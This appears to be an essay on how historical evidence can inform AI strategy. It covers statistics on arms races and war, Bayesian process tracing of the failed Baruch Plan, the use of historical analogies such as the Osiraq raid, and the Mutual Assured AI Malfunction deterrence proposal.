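Newer data give rates close to Sample's. Among confrontations between strategic rivals, 21 percent of those that came after a mutual build-up became wars (20 of 95), compared with 8 percent of the others (180 of 2,229). The list of build-ups is provisional, but the roughly threefold difference has now appeared with different disputes and measures.

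### Three explanations for the link

Crescenzi and Diehl replied to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), asking whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. The advice differs depending on whether a race causes war, the expectation of war causes a race, or a bitter rivalry causes both.

*A Twist of Truth* (Morrow 1989) describes one way an arms race could cause a war. Rivals rarely build at the same speed, so the advantage shifts between them. A state that is temporarily ahead may attack before its opponent catches up. If Morrow is right, the size of these shifts matters more than how much the two states spend, and an agreement to build at the same pace could reduce the danger without ending the race.

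If states arm because they expect to fight, the arms race is a symptom of the conflict between them. A government that expects an invasion in three years will buy weapons now, and statistics will show a build-up followed by a war. Stopping the build-up wouldn't remove the reason for the invasion and might make the invasion easier.

*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that arms races are most likely when rivals compete over something they care about a great deal. States are presumably also more willing to fight over such things, so a single dispute could plausibly cause both an arms race and a war.

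The next table uses invented numbers to show how rivalry could create the whole pattern. In this example, races have no effect. Disputes between bitter rivals become wars 30 percent of the time and other disputes 5 percent of the time, whether or not there was a race. But bitter rivals race much more often.

| | Disputes after a race | Wars | Disputes without a race | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
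| Bitter rivals | 40 | 12 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Other states | 20 | 1 (5%) | 180 | 9 (5%) |
| All | 60 | 13 (22%) | 200 | 15 (7.5%) |

In the bottom row, disputes that follow a race are about three times as likely to become wars, much as Sample found. A government that relied on that row would expect an arms treaty to save lives, but in this example the treaty would change nothing.

Researchers can test whether rivalry explains the link between arms races and war by comparing rivals only with other rivals. Gibler and colleagues did this, and also used a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into a war as separate steps, and they still found the link. Rivalry is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but some rivals are more hostile than others, and the most hostile may be the ones that race.

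Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl took the comparison further in 2011 by separating the early and late stages of a rivalry. They found that arms races were associated with war late in a long rivalry but not early in one. Mikelson discusses this result in *Measuring Militarization and the Link with Interstate Conflict*, an honours thesis at the University of Michigan. He objects that even in an old rivalry, states choose when to arm, and they may do so when they have private reasons to expect war. Sample disagreed with the 2011 conclusion because she found in a later study that build-ups made escalation more likely between non-rivals as well as rivals.

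If Rider and colleagues are right, the effect of a race depends on its setting, and Mill's methods can't handle that kind of interaction. A historian who compared two young rivalries would conclude that races are safe, but would conclude the opposite from two old ones.

The link between arms races and war may also depend on the period. Mikelson reports that Michael Colaresi and William Thompson found that races were associated with war before 1945 and after the Cold War, but not during it. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation for the gap, since they might have made leaders more careful even as they spent more. They can't easily explain why the link returned after the Cold War, when they still existed. The link may have returned because many of the later races were between states without nuclear weapons.

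This evidence makes arguments for arming ahead of a rival look weak, because nobody has found that mutual build-ups generally make rivals less likely to fight. It is less clear how much of the threefold difference a treaty would remove. Most likely, races add some danger to disputes between established rivals, and hostility and the expectation of war account for an unknown share of the remaining difference.

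### Spending more and fighting less

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) seems to point the other way. It uses data on 161 countries over 75 years and compares each country with itself at different times, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as a hostile neighbour. It also adjusts for worldwide trends and for whether the country was already in a conflict. A rise in military spending had no detectable effect on conflict in the next two or three years. A 12 percent rise, the size of a typical yearly change, was associated with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later.

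That is 2 percent of the original risk, not two percentage points. Countries in the data were in a conflict 26 percent of the time, so a 12 percent rise in spending would reduce that share to about 25.5 percent.

Benmelech and Monteiro think the true reduction is probably larger. States often spend more because they expect a conflict (the second explanation for the arms race link), which makes spending look more dangerous than it is. But other biases could work the opposite way. For example, a country that is getting richer can afford more weapons and may also have fewer rebellions, and comparing a country with itself doesn't remove this effect.

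The finding also concerns a different subject from Sample's. In the country-level data, the reduction came from civil conflicts in democracies, and a democracy that discourages rebels by expanding its army isn't in an arms race. Spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states. Among autocracies, a 12 percent rise in spending went with a slightly higher risk of conflict.

Benmelech and Monteiro's analysis of pairs of countries is more relevant to arms races, because it uses the combined military spending of both states. They found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. When they also counted indirect conflicts, such as one state supporting the other's enemies, an 11 percent rise in joint spending was associated with a 5.3 percent lower risk of conflict ten years later. That estimate is based on only 61 conflicts. Joint spending can also rise because one state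 is arming alone, the same weakness that critics found in Wallace's index.

They also found that higher spending makes wars deadlier. A 12 percent rise in spending was associated with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year, though the spender's own side had fewer deaths. A strategist who cares about the total harm from war would have to weigh this against any reduction in how often wars happen.

Mikelson tries to separate deterrence from preparation for war by distinguishing stocks from flows. Tanks and trained soldiers are stocks, which take years to build up, while this year's budget is a flow, which a government can raise as soon as it feels threatened. Larger stocks were associated with less conflict between states, which supports the idea that arms deter war. The distinction is useful, but a government that foresees a war many years ahead will also build up stocks to prepare for it.

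All these studies also depend on figures for military spending, which governments have reasons to hide. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) warns that missing values and measurement error threaten the validity of existing findings, and offers a new dataset that estimates the missing figures. Errors matter most when a study turns spending into a yes-or-no label, because a small mistake can then move a pair of states from one category to the other.

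### Does the AI rivalry count as an arms race?

Strategists who cite this research in arguments about AI usually have the United States and China in mind. Mikelson reports that Gibler and colleagues and Rider and colleagues define an arms race using increases of more than 8 percent in military spending or personnel by both states over three years. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026), American military spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025 to $954 billion, while China's rose by 7.4 percent to an estimated $336 billion.

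If spending has to grow by 8 percent every year, neither China nor the United States qualified in 2025, though China came close enough that an error in the estimate could change the result. If spending has to grow by only 8 percent in total over three years, China's growth in 2025 alone nearly met the threshold. US spending fell in 2025, so it would have needed to grow by about 17 percent over the other two years to reach the threshold.

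The fall in American spending may be misleading. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter attributes it mainly to the lack of new military aid for Ukraine. It also quotes a SIPRI director who expects the fall to be short-lived because Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. An 8 percent increase would take spending to about $1.03 trillion. If the United States and China both passed the threshold every year from 2026, they would complete their first three-year race in 2028.

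A larger difficulty is that these measures count soldiers and defence budgets, so two countries could compete fiercely over AI through private companies and their data centres without appearing in the data. An analyst could instead define a race by spending on AI chips and data centres, which would surely pass an 8 percent threshold in the United States. But Sample's 26 percent wouldn't apply to a race defined this way, because she calculated it for states that were building up their armed forces. An analyst who uses the broader definition to call the AI rivalry an arms race therefore can't take the risk of war from studies that counted only military build-ups.

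The research is more relevant to relations between the United States and China than to AI itself. The two countries are long-standing rivals who seriously disagree over Taiwan, the setting in which Rider and colleagues found arms races to be dangerous. If competition over AI leads both governments to expand their armed forces quickly, the historical rates are a reasonable starting point for estimating the risk of war. Those rates give only the risk that a dispute becomes a war, so a forecaster would also need to estimate how likely a serious dispute is.

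### Going through every case

Rates can't easily show whether an arms race caused a war or merely came before it, and a study of one war can't show how common its causes are. Some political scientists try to avoid both problems with large-N qualitative analysis, in which they define a population of rare events and examine the causes in every case.

The researcher first proposes a mechanism, such as Morrow's temptation to attack while ahead, and works out what evidence it should leave behind. The researcher then lists all the cases the claim covers and checks each one for that evidence and for signs of rival explanations. This makes it possible to count how often the mechanism operated, not just how often the cause and the outcome occurred together.

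Dale Copeland examined forty periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 to see whether leaders' expectations about future trade affected their decisions. He concluded that economic ties played a moderate or strong part in thirty of them. Dan Reiter examined 67 wars and found that very few were preemptive, meaning that a state attacked because it thought its enemy was about to. This suggests that wars begun by a panicked first strike, which some people fear arms races will cause, have been rare.

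Examining every case doesn't help if the researcher chose the wrong population. A list of wars can show how many followed an arms race, but it leaves out races that ended peacefully. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that 647 of 649 men with lung cancer were smokers, as were 622 of 649 men with other illnesses. The evidence against smoking came from comparing the two groups, since the 99.7 percent rate among the cancer patients could not show a link by itself.

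Studying every arms race, whether or not war followed, is therefore better. Mikelson says that Gibler and colleagues' data contain 71 competitive build-ups. A historian could record when each government involved began to plan for war. If most governments that fought had begun planning for war before the build-up, the expectation of war would look like the main explanation. If they had planned only for defence until one side pulled ahead, Morrow's explanation would look better. Races that ended without a war would show how often leaders had the same opportunity to attack and didn't take it.

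Seventy-one cases is close to the practical limit. In a study of more than seventy transitions to democracy, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman gave each case no more than about two pages. Two pages may be enough to date a war plan, but they are rarely enough to judge whether leaders would have kept the peace without an arms race. As with the deterrence crises, knowing how each case ended could also bias the historian's judgement of what governments intended, and it would be hard to hide the outcome of a case as famous as 1914.

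## Testing explanations within a single case: the Baruch Plan

In political science, process tracing means testing rival explanations of one case against detailed evidence from inside it, instead of comparing many cases. A detective does this when testing theories about a murder against fingerprints, phone records and the suspects' stories. Historians can do the same with a failed treaty by asking what each explanation would lead them to expect in the archives.

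The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied it for lessons about technologies such as AI. Because this is only one case, they rely less on its outcome than on the many moments when leaders received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. With process tracing, a researcher can use every memo and speech that bears on why the plan failed, whereas under Mill's methods the whole episode counts as one failure.

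### Four tests for a clue

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four ways a piece of evidence can test an explanation. Suppose the explanation is that fear of nuclear retaliation stopped a leader from attacking.

- A straw in the wind is only slightly more likely if the claim is true. The leader may have given a speech about the horrors of nuclear war, but leaders often do that anyway.
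- A claim has to pass a hoop test to remain plausible. The leader must have considered attacking, so there should be some trace of a plan. Finding one proves little, since armies plan many attacks that nobody orders.
- A smoking gun strongly supports the claim if it turns up, such as minutes in which the leader cancels the attack for fear of retaliation. Failing to find it means little, because few leaders let anyone write such things down.
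- A doubly decisive test nearly settles the matter either way. A full recording of the meeting where the leader decided might do so.

Each test has two likelihoods, the probability of finding the clue if the claim is true and the probability of finding it if the claim is false. In the next table, a researcher starts at even odds and looks for one clue of each kind. The smoking-gun likelihoods come from an illustration by the political scientist Andrew Bennett, and the others are invented.

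| Test | Chance of finding the clue if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the clue turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Finding the smoking gun raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of four, and failing to find the hoop clue lowers them by the same factor. No result makes the claim certainly true or certainly false, because archives can be destroyed and witnesses can lie.

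### Adding up the clues

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, think researchers don't need the four labels, since clues differ in strength by degree. They point out that Bennett's smoking gun has a likelihood ratio of only 4, which they consider too weak for the name. They prefer to estimate the likelihoods directly and apply Bayes' rule.

Their procedure starts with a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses. The alternatives to a hypothesis have to be specific, because its simple denial could cover very different possibilities. Suppose the police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove could easily be there even though its owner is innocent if the only other suspect is a bitter former spouse who might have planted it, but that is much less likely if the only other suspect is a stranger.

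Hypotheses can be mutually exclusive even when they involve several causes. If a president broke a promise, one hypothesis could be that the motive was concern for voters, another that it was greed, and others could each propose a different mixture of the two.

The researcher then sets the prior odds. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving each hypothesis the same probability, or repeating the analysis with several sets of priors to see how much the choice of priors affects the result.

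For each clue, the researcher imagines that each hypothesis in turn is true and judges how surprising the clue would be. If the clue is a statement, the evidence is that a particular person said it, whether or not it is true. For example, a president's adviser might say that a stirring speech persuaded Congress to pass a pension reform, but the adviser would have good reason to say the same thing if the president's staff had bribed Congress.

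Clues can also depend on one another. If an official tells an interviewer a story that a newspaper printed months earlier, the official may have read it there. The researcher therefore has to judge how surprising the interview is to someone who already knows about the article.

Finally, the researcher converts each likelihood ratio into decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio).

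A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. A negative weight favours the rival hypothesis. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their weights, so the researcher can add up the clues. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for a clue that strongly favours one hypothesis, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

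### Why Chile's opposition gave up a tax break

Fairfield and Charman tried the method on a case Fairfield had studied through interviews and archives. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax benefit for shareholders among the richest 0.5 percent of the population. The right-wing opposition had long defended the benefit and had enough Senate votes to save it. But its presidential candidate had been blaming the government for inequality, and when President Lagos publicly challenged the opposition to help abolish the benefit within 24 hours, it agreed.

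Fairfield's explanation is that the challenge made the opposition afraid of losing votes in a close election about inequality. The analysis compares this with three rival explanations. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged compromise. Wealthy supporters may have stopped caring about the benefit, because a 1998 law had closed it to newcomers and the number of eligible shares had fallen. Or the opposition may have followed the interests of the median voter, whose views fall in the middle of the range of opinion, as some theories predict parties always do.

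The table gives the weight of each clue in favour of Fairfield's explanation, in decibels.

| Clue | Against institutions | Against loss of interest | Against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked the same change several times since 1990 | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Government insiders credited the president's challenge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier talks with business about ending the benefit had failed | 26 | 30 | 26 |
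| An adviser said right-wing legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| A right-leaning newspaper reported that the candidate's advisers saw a trap | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| A right-wing deputy said the party gave way to protect its candidate | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Total | 156 | 133 | 115 |

The government insiders' statements get only 10 decibels because they made the government look clever, so insiders might have said the same thing even if the challenge had made no difference. The deputy's admission embarrassed his own party, so Fairfield and Charman put the chance of hearing it at only 5 percent if Fairfield's explanation was right, and at about a thousandth of that if it was wrong. The adviser's remark doesn't distinguish her explanation from the median-voter theory, since the opposition would worry about votes under both.

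The smallest total, 115 decibels, means odds of more than 300 billion to 1. Fairfield and Charman imagine a sceptic who initially puts Fairfield's explanation 50 decibels behind each rival. The sceptic would still end up favouring it by more than 3 million to 1.

Nobody should be that sure why a party changed its vote. The odds apply only if exactly one of the four explanations is correct, which rules out a combination such as the president's challenge working because wealthy supporters had also lost interest. The weights are also rough, since Fairfield and Charman used 30 decibels as the standard figure for any strong clue. They checked the result by taking the clues in a different order, which shouldn't affect it. On the first attempt, some combined likelihoods differed by several orders of magnitude, and they adjusted the numbers until the two versions agreed.

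They also tested much weaker clues by cutting most of the likelihood ratios by a factor of 50. Someone who starts at even odds would still favour Fairfield's explanation over its closest rival by more than 10,000 to 1, but the sceptic would now favour the median-voter explanation by about 9 to 1. Fairfield's explanation is clearly the best of the four for anyone without a strong prior against it, though the exact odds mean very little.

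### What Baruch proposed

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American government then had to decide what to propose to the commission. A committee of officials, advised by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

The consultants believed inspections alone couldn't prevent cheating. They wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work itself, while countries continued with peaceful research and power stations. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

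President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed several parts of it. The report had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch demanded swift punishment for violators and wanted to stop countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process, having given up very little.

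Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Gromyko later said his government couldn't accept Baruch's proposals even in part, according to OSTI's *international control*, an official American history.

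In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Two explanations for the Soviet refusal

One explanation for the Soviet rejection is that the plan's terms seemed to give the United States a lasting advantage. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues hold this view and conclude that rivals won't see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The other explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan, even a fairer one.

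We can make these explanations mutually exclusive by asking whether Stalin would have accepted effective inspections on balanced terms, with the Americans ending bomb production when inspectors entered the Soviet Union. He would have accepted if the terms were the obstacle, but not if he was determined to have his own bomb or to keep inspectors out. The terms could still have been unfair under the second explanation, but fairer ones wouldn't have helped.

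So the unfairness of the terms, the most obvious evidence for the first explanation, doesn't count for much. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The plan required it to disclose information about both immediately. The unfairness of the terms is a hoop test for the first explanation, which would be wrong if the terms had been balanced. But Baruch might well have written one-sided terms whatever Stalin was willing to accept.

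Gromyko's counter-plan seems to favour the second explanation. If Stalin had wanted a balanced agreement, his delegate could have proposed simultaneous concessions by both sides. Instead, the Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs almost at once and provided for much weaker enforcement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that historians think Moscow offered it as propaganda and didn't expect the Americans to accept. The plan could also have been an extreme opening bid, which negotiators often make before they compromise.

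*Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs during most of the transition. We would expect this complaint if the terms were the real obstacle. But a government that wanted no agreement might have made the same complaint because it would sound reasonable abroad. The article also isn't evidence independent of the counter-plan, since *Pravda* followed the official line.

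About forty years later, Gromyko, who was in a good position to know, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, which suggests that Stalin's refusal may have depended on what he expected from the Americans.

The next table uses illustrative numbers to show how two reasonable readers might judge these clues. The first percentage in each pair is the chance of the clue if the terms were the obstacle, and the second is the chance if Stalin would have refused any plan. Positive weights favour the second explanation.

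| Clue | First reader | Weight (dB) | Second reader | Weight (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided American terms | 100%, 80% | −1 | 100%, 80% | −1 |
| Gromyko's counter-plan | 20%, 60% | +5 | 50%, 60% | +1 |
| *Pravda*'s complaint, given the counter-plan | 75%, 60% | −1 | 80%, 40% | −3 |
| Gromyko's later statement | 10%, 40% | +6 | 30%, 40% | +1 |
| Total | | +9 | | −2 |

If both start at even odds, the first reader ends up 88 percent confident that Stalin would have refused any plan, and the second 39 percent. Their readings of the evidence differ by 11 decibels, 9 of which come from the two clues involving Gromyko. The second reader treats Gromyko's counter-plan as an opening bid and takes his later remark about Truman seriously. The two readers could make more progress by looking for Gromyko's instructions than by arguing further about whether Baruch was fair.

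Stalin's full commitment to building a bomb after August 1945 does little to distinguish the two explanations, because a leader who hoped for a fair agreement would probably also have continued building until he got one. His opposition to foreign inspectors is more informative. If it was twice as likely under the second explanation, it adds 3 decibels, which brings the first reader to 94 percent and the second to 56 percent. The evidence therefore seems to favour the view that Stalin would have refused any plan with effective inspections, but not by enough to rule out the other explanation.

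Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians mostly reach the same conclusion. We shouldn't add the historians' opinion as another clue, though, because they based it partly on the evidence already in the table.

Better evidence may come from Stalin's personal files. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces a collection of them, mostly about the talks in the last three months of 1946. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the Soviet position closely but didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Their close attention is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since Stalin would have watched the talks whether he wanted a deal or a propaganda victory. A private note listing terms he would accept would be smoking-gun evidence that he wanted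 a deal.

Even if the first explanation is right, a fair plan might still have failed because of the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States had cut its army after the war and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. By mid-1946, the administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans could also have shown them where to bomb. Stalin's reasons for refusing are therefore only part of why no agreement was possible.

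### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The political scientist Sherry Zaks argues that researchers often have no sound basis for numbers like these. Bennett, Fairfield and Charman replied with an example about a murder in which two suspects, Adam and Bertrand, might have acted alone or together. Zaks then added a sighting of Adam's car near the scene and calculated that the two men acting together was about 1,100 times as likely as Bertrand acting alone.

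To get that figure, she had to guess how often Adam drove through the area for innocent reasons, and chose one trip in ten. If he lived nearby and his car was just as likely to be there whether or not he was guilty, the ratio would fall below 170. Zaks doubts that the method can cope with real politics when such a simple murder leaves so many questions unanswered.

Bennett (2022) defends the method in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman. He relays the political scientist Macartan Humphreys's remark that researchers have to make these judgements anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them more transparent and reliable. He adds that nobody has ever proposed writing up a formal analysis of every clue in a case, and he expects most researchers to use the method informally or for a few important clues.

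Bennett also answers some of Zaks's more technical objections. She had argued that the number of comparisons grows very quickly as a researcher adds hypotheses. He replies that the researcher need only compare each hypothesis with the same reference hypothesis, just as weighing a watermelon and a cantaloupe against peanuts also shows how their weights compare.

Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning numbers to this kind of evidence involves a lot of arbitrariness. They think two rational people with the same information should in principle assign the same probabilities, but they accept that some subjectivity is unavoidable in practice. They see the method as useful for finding exactly where scholars disagree and for training researchers to reason more carefully.

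Zaks is right that the numbers are often guesses, and the Chilean case shows how easily guesses can add up to absurd confidence. But researchers who leave the numbers out are still guessing. After trying both versions of the method, Zaks became more sceptical of the verbal one, because it lets researchers avoid justifying their probabilities. With the Baruch Plan, the totals of +9 and −2 decibels matter less than the finding that most of the gap between them comes from how the two readers interpret Gromyko.

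### From one case to many

Even a document that proved why Stalin refused the Baruch Plan would explain only one failure. From that one failure, Laplace's rule gives a two-in-three chance that the next such plan would fail, with a 95 percent interval for the true failure rate of about 16 to 99 percent. Knowing the cause doesn't narrow that range unless we also know how often the same cause is present elsewhere. For example, if Stalin would have refused any plan, a forecaster needs to know how many other leaders would do the same.

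In 2015 Humphreys and Alan Jacobs published a model that combines evidence from within and across cases. They sort cases into four types, according to how the outcome would respond to a possible cause. If the cause is fair terms and the outcome is an agreement, the types are:

- Adverse: the sides would agree only if the terms were unfair.
- Beneficial: they would agree only if the terms were fair.
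- Chronic: they wouldn't agree on either terms.
- Destined: they would agree on either.

The Baruch Plan had unfair terms and produced no agreement, so the case must be either "beneficial", meaning that fair terms would have produced an agreement, or "chronic", meaning that even fair terms would not have. These two types correspond to the two explanations, provided the Americans would have accepted fair terms too.

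We can't observe a case's type directly, because we see only one outcome for each case. The model starts from prior beliefs about how common each type is and how often each type leaves particular clues. It then applies Bayes' rule to the terms and outcome of every case, plus the clues from cases that historians have studied closely, to update the estimated shares of the four types.

In an invented example, 6 of 10 fair plans and 2 of 10 unfair plans led to agreement. If those shares hold for all cases and no case is adverse, 20 percent of cases are destined, because they would produce agreement even on unfair terms. Another 40 percent, the difference between 60 and 20, are beneficial, and the remaining 40 percent are chronic. A failed unfair plan is therefore equally likely to be beneficial or chronic, which gives the even odds that the two readers started from. After considering the clues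 from inside the case, the first reader puts the probability of chronic at 88 percent.

Historians' findings about individual cases can also correct the comparison between cases. In this example, if the comparison is right, no more than about half of the eight failed unfair plans should be chronic. If historians judged from the archives that six were, the comparison would probably be exaggerating the benefit of fair terms, perhaps because countries offered them mainly to rivals that already wanted an agreement.

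Fairfield and Charman consider Humphreys and Jacobs's model more complicated than necessary for explaining a single case, partly because its four types don't describe how a cause works. That seems right for someone who only wants to know why Stalin refused. A strategist who wants to know how often a fairer offer would succeed needs something like this model, and data on many other plans. Bennett warns that applying lessons from one case to others that differ in important ways would probably require many adjustments.

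## Judging whether a lesson carries over to AI

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, the reactor at the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme, in a single raid. American and Israeli officials later cited the raid's success when they considered bombing nuclear sites in Iran. Whether the lesson applied to Iran depended on why the raid had worked, because an analogy supports a conclusion only if whatever caused the old outcome is also present in the new case.

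The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps checked this for Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They listed three conditions that had helped earlier attacks succeed, and thought Iran met none of them. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, but Iran had spread its out. Attackers have to know where the targets are, and Iran had kept an enrichment plant near Qom secret until 2009. After the Osiraq raid, France refused Iraq further nuclear help, but Iran depended less on foreign suppliers and had the experts to rebuild.

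Iraq and Iran also had authoritarian governments. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country's nuclear programme than a democracy's. The type of government therefore helps predict whether states will consider an attack, but an authoritarian government doesn't make the bombing more effective.

In 2012 they also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied, because Israel and Iran had never openly fought a war. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so that reason arguably no longer held when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. The attack is therefore consistent with their explanation, but anyone still relying on the forecast needed to check whether its conditions had changed.

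### How leaders have used analogies

The historian Ernest May studied how American leaders used the past in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). According to History News Network's *History and Military Policy*, May concluded that these leaders "ordinarily use history badly", usually by drawing simple parallels with recent events. Franklin Roosevelt was so anxious to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after the First World War that he worried too much about a German and Japanese revival and too little about the Soviet Union.

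May's example from 1950 shows how quickly an analogy can replace earlier analysis. The United States had planned not to use its own forces in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South, President Truman and his advisers compared the invasion with the aggression of the 1930s and went to war. Concessions to Hitler had been so dangerous because his early moves were steps towards further conquests. The comparison was sound only if the same was true of North Korea's invasion, and not if its leaders wanted only Korea.

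People also draw different lessons from the same case at different times. May, writing as the Vietnam War ended in defeat, questioned the decision to fight in Korea at all. Decades later, Dan Reiter and Paul Poast blamed the invasion of South Korea on an earlier cut in American forces there, which left too few troops to deter it.

Leaders might choose a policy first and look for a parallel afterwards, in which case correcting the parallel wouldn't change the policy. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argues that leaders also use analogies to think through decisions. He studied the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam. Officials used comparisons with Munich and Korea to judge what was at stake, and both comparisons favoured intervention. Korea also suggested limiting the intervention, since China had entered that war when American troops advanced towards its border.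 The French defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a warning against intervening.

If Khong is right, choosing a better analogy could change a decision. In a paper for the US Air Force's university, Jeffrey Record examines the danger that future American leaders may know little about the Cold War but still base critical decisions on what they think it taught. This danger is especially relevant to AI strategy.

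### Giving past cases less weight

A past case can be partly relevant. One way to allow for this is to give it a relevance weight, w, between 0 and 1, and count it as that fraction of a case. With a uniform prior and the same weight for every case, s events in n cases give

posterior = Beta(1 + ws, 1 + w(n − s)).

Statisticians use the same method, called a power prior, to combine old clinical trials with new ones. The next table applies it to Allison's sixteen rivalries, twelve of which ended in war.

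| Weight | The record counts as | Average rate of war | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 wars in 16 cases | 72% | 50–90% |
| 0.5 | 6 in 8 | 70% | 40–93% |
| 0.25 | 3 in 4 | 67% | 28–95% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 in 1.6 | 61% | 15–96% |

A lower weight changes the average only a little but makes the range much wider. At a weight of 0.25, the record still slightly favours war, but the range now includes rates below one in three. As the weight falls further, the average moves towards the prior, which here is 50 percent.

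The weights can differ from case to case. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons changed how great powers behave might count the fourteen older rivalries at 0.25 each and the two after 1945 in full. That gives 3 wars and 2.5 peaceful outcomes, and the average falls to 53 percent.

Someone has to choose these weights, because counting cases doesn't determine them. The choice requires knowledge of both the old cases and the new one. A historian may know what restrained leaders in 1962, and an AI engineer may know how quickly a company could recover from sabotage, but few people know both. In practice, the person making the argument usually chooses the weights, often after seeing which cases support it. Two people who agree about every historical fact could reasonably choose weights of 0.1 and 0.8 for the same case.

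As with reference classes, it helps to choose the weights before looking at the outcomes and to report results for several weights. If the conclusion changes when the weight goes from 0.25 to 0.5, the argument depends more on the choice of weight than on the history.

Weighting also can't account for a past success that makes a future one less likely. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought Iran had probably learned from the attacks on Iraq and Syria to spread out its facilities. If so, even a low positive weight on those successes would push a forecast for Iran in the wrong direction.

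### What MAIM claims

The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a good test of these methods because its supporters and critics have both written out their reasoning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin by arguing that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it could destroy them. They expect rivals to treat either prospect as a threat to their survival.

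They then argue that rivals could stop such a project. Spies could steal plans, and hackers or insiders could quietly spoil the training of a model. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. They conclude that any state bidding for dominance should expect sabotage and therefore hold back.

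The closest precedents are therefore attacks on unfinished weapons programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and contrast it with MAD, which relies on retaliation.

That answers critics who object that MAIM lacks some feature of MAD. But it also means that decades without nuclear war provide little direct support for MAIM. They matter mainly because fear of nuclear retaliation might stop a state from sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival.

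### Attacks considered and attacks made

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks that governments made and attacks they seriously considered but decided against. The table uses his account up to 2007 and adds Iran. It leaves out attacks during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway. It also leaves out American strikes on Iraq in the 1990s, which followed from the Gulf War. When allies had plans against the same target, the table counts them as one case.

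| Target | State that considered attacking | When | Did it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | United States | 1950s | No |
| China | United States | Early 1960s | No |
| China | Soviet Union | 1969 | No |
| Israel | Egypt | 1967 | No |
| South Africa | Soviet Union | 1970s | No |
| Iraq | Israel | 1981 | Yes |
| Israel | Libya | After the Osiraq raid | No |
| Pakistan | India | 1982–87 | No |
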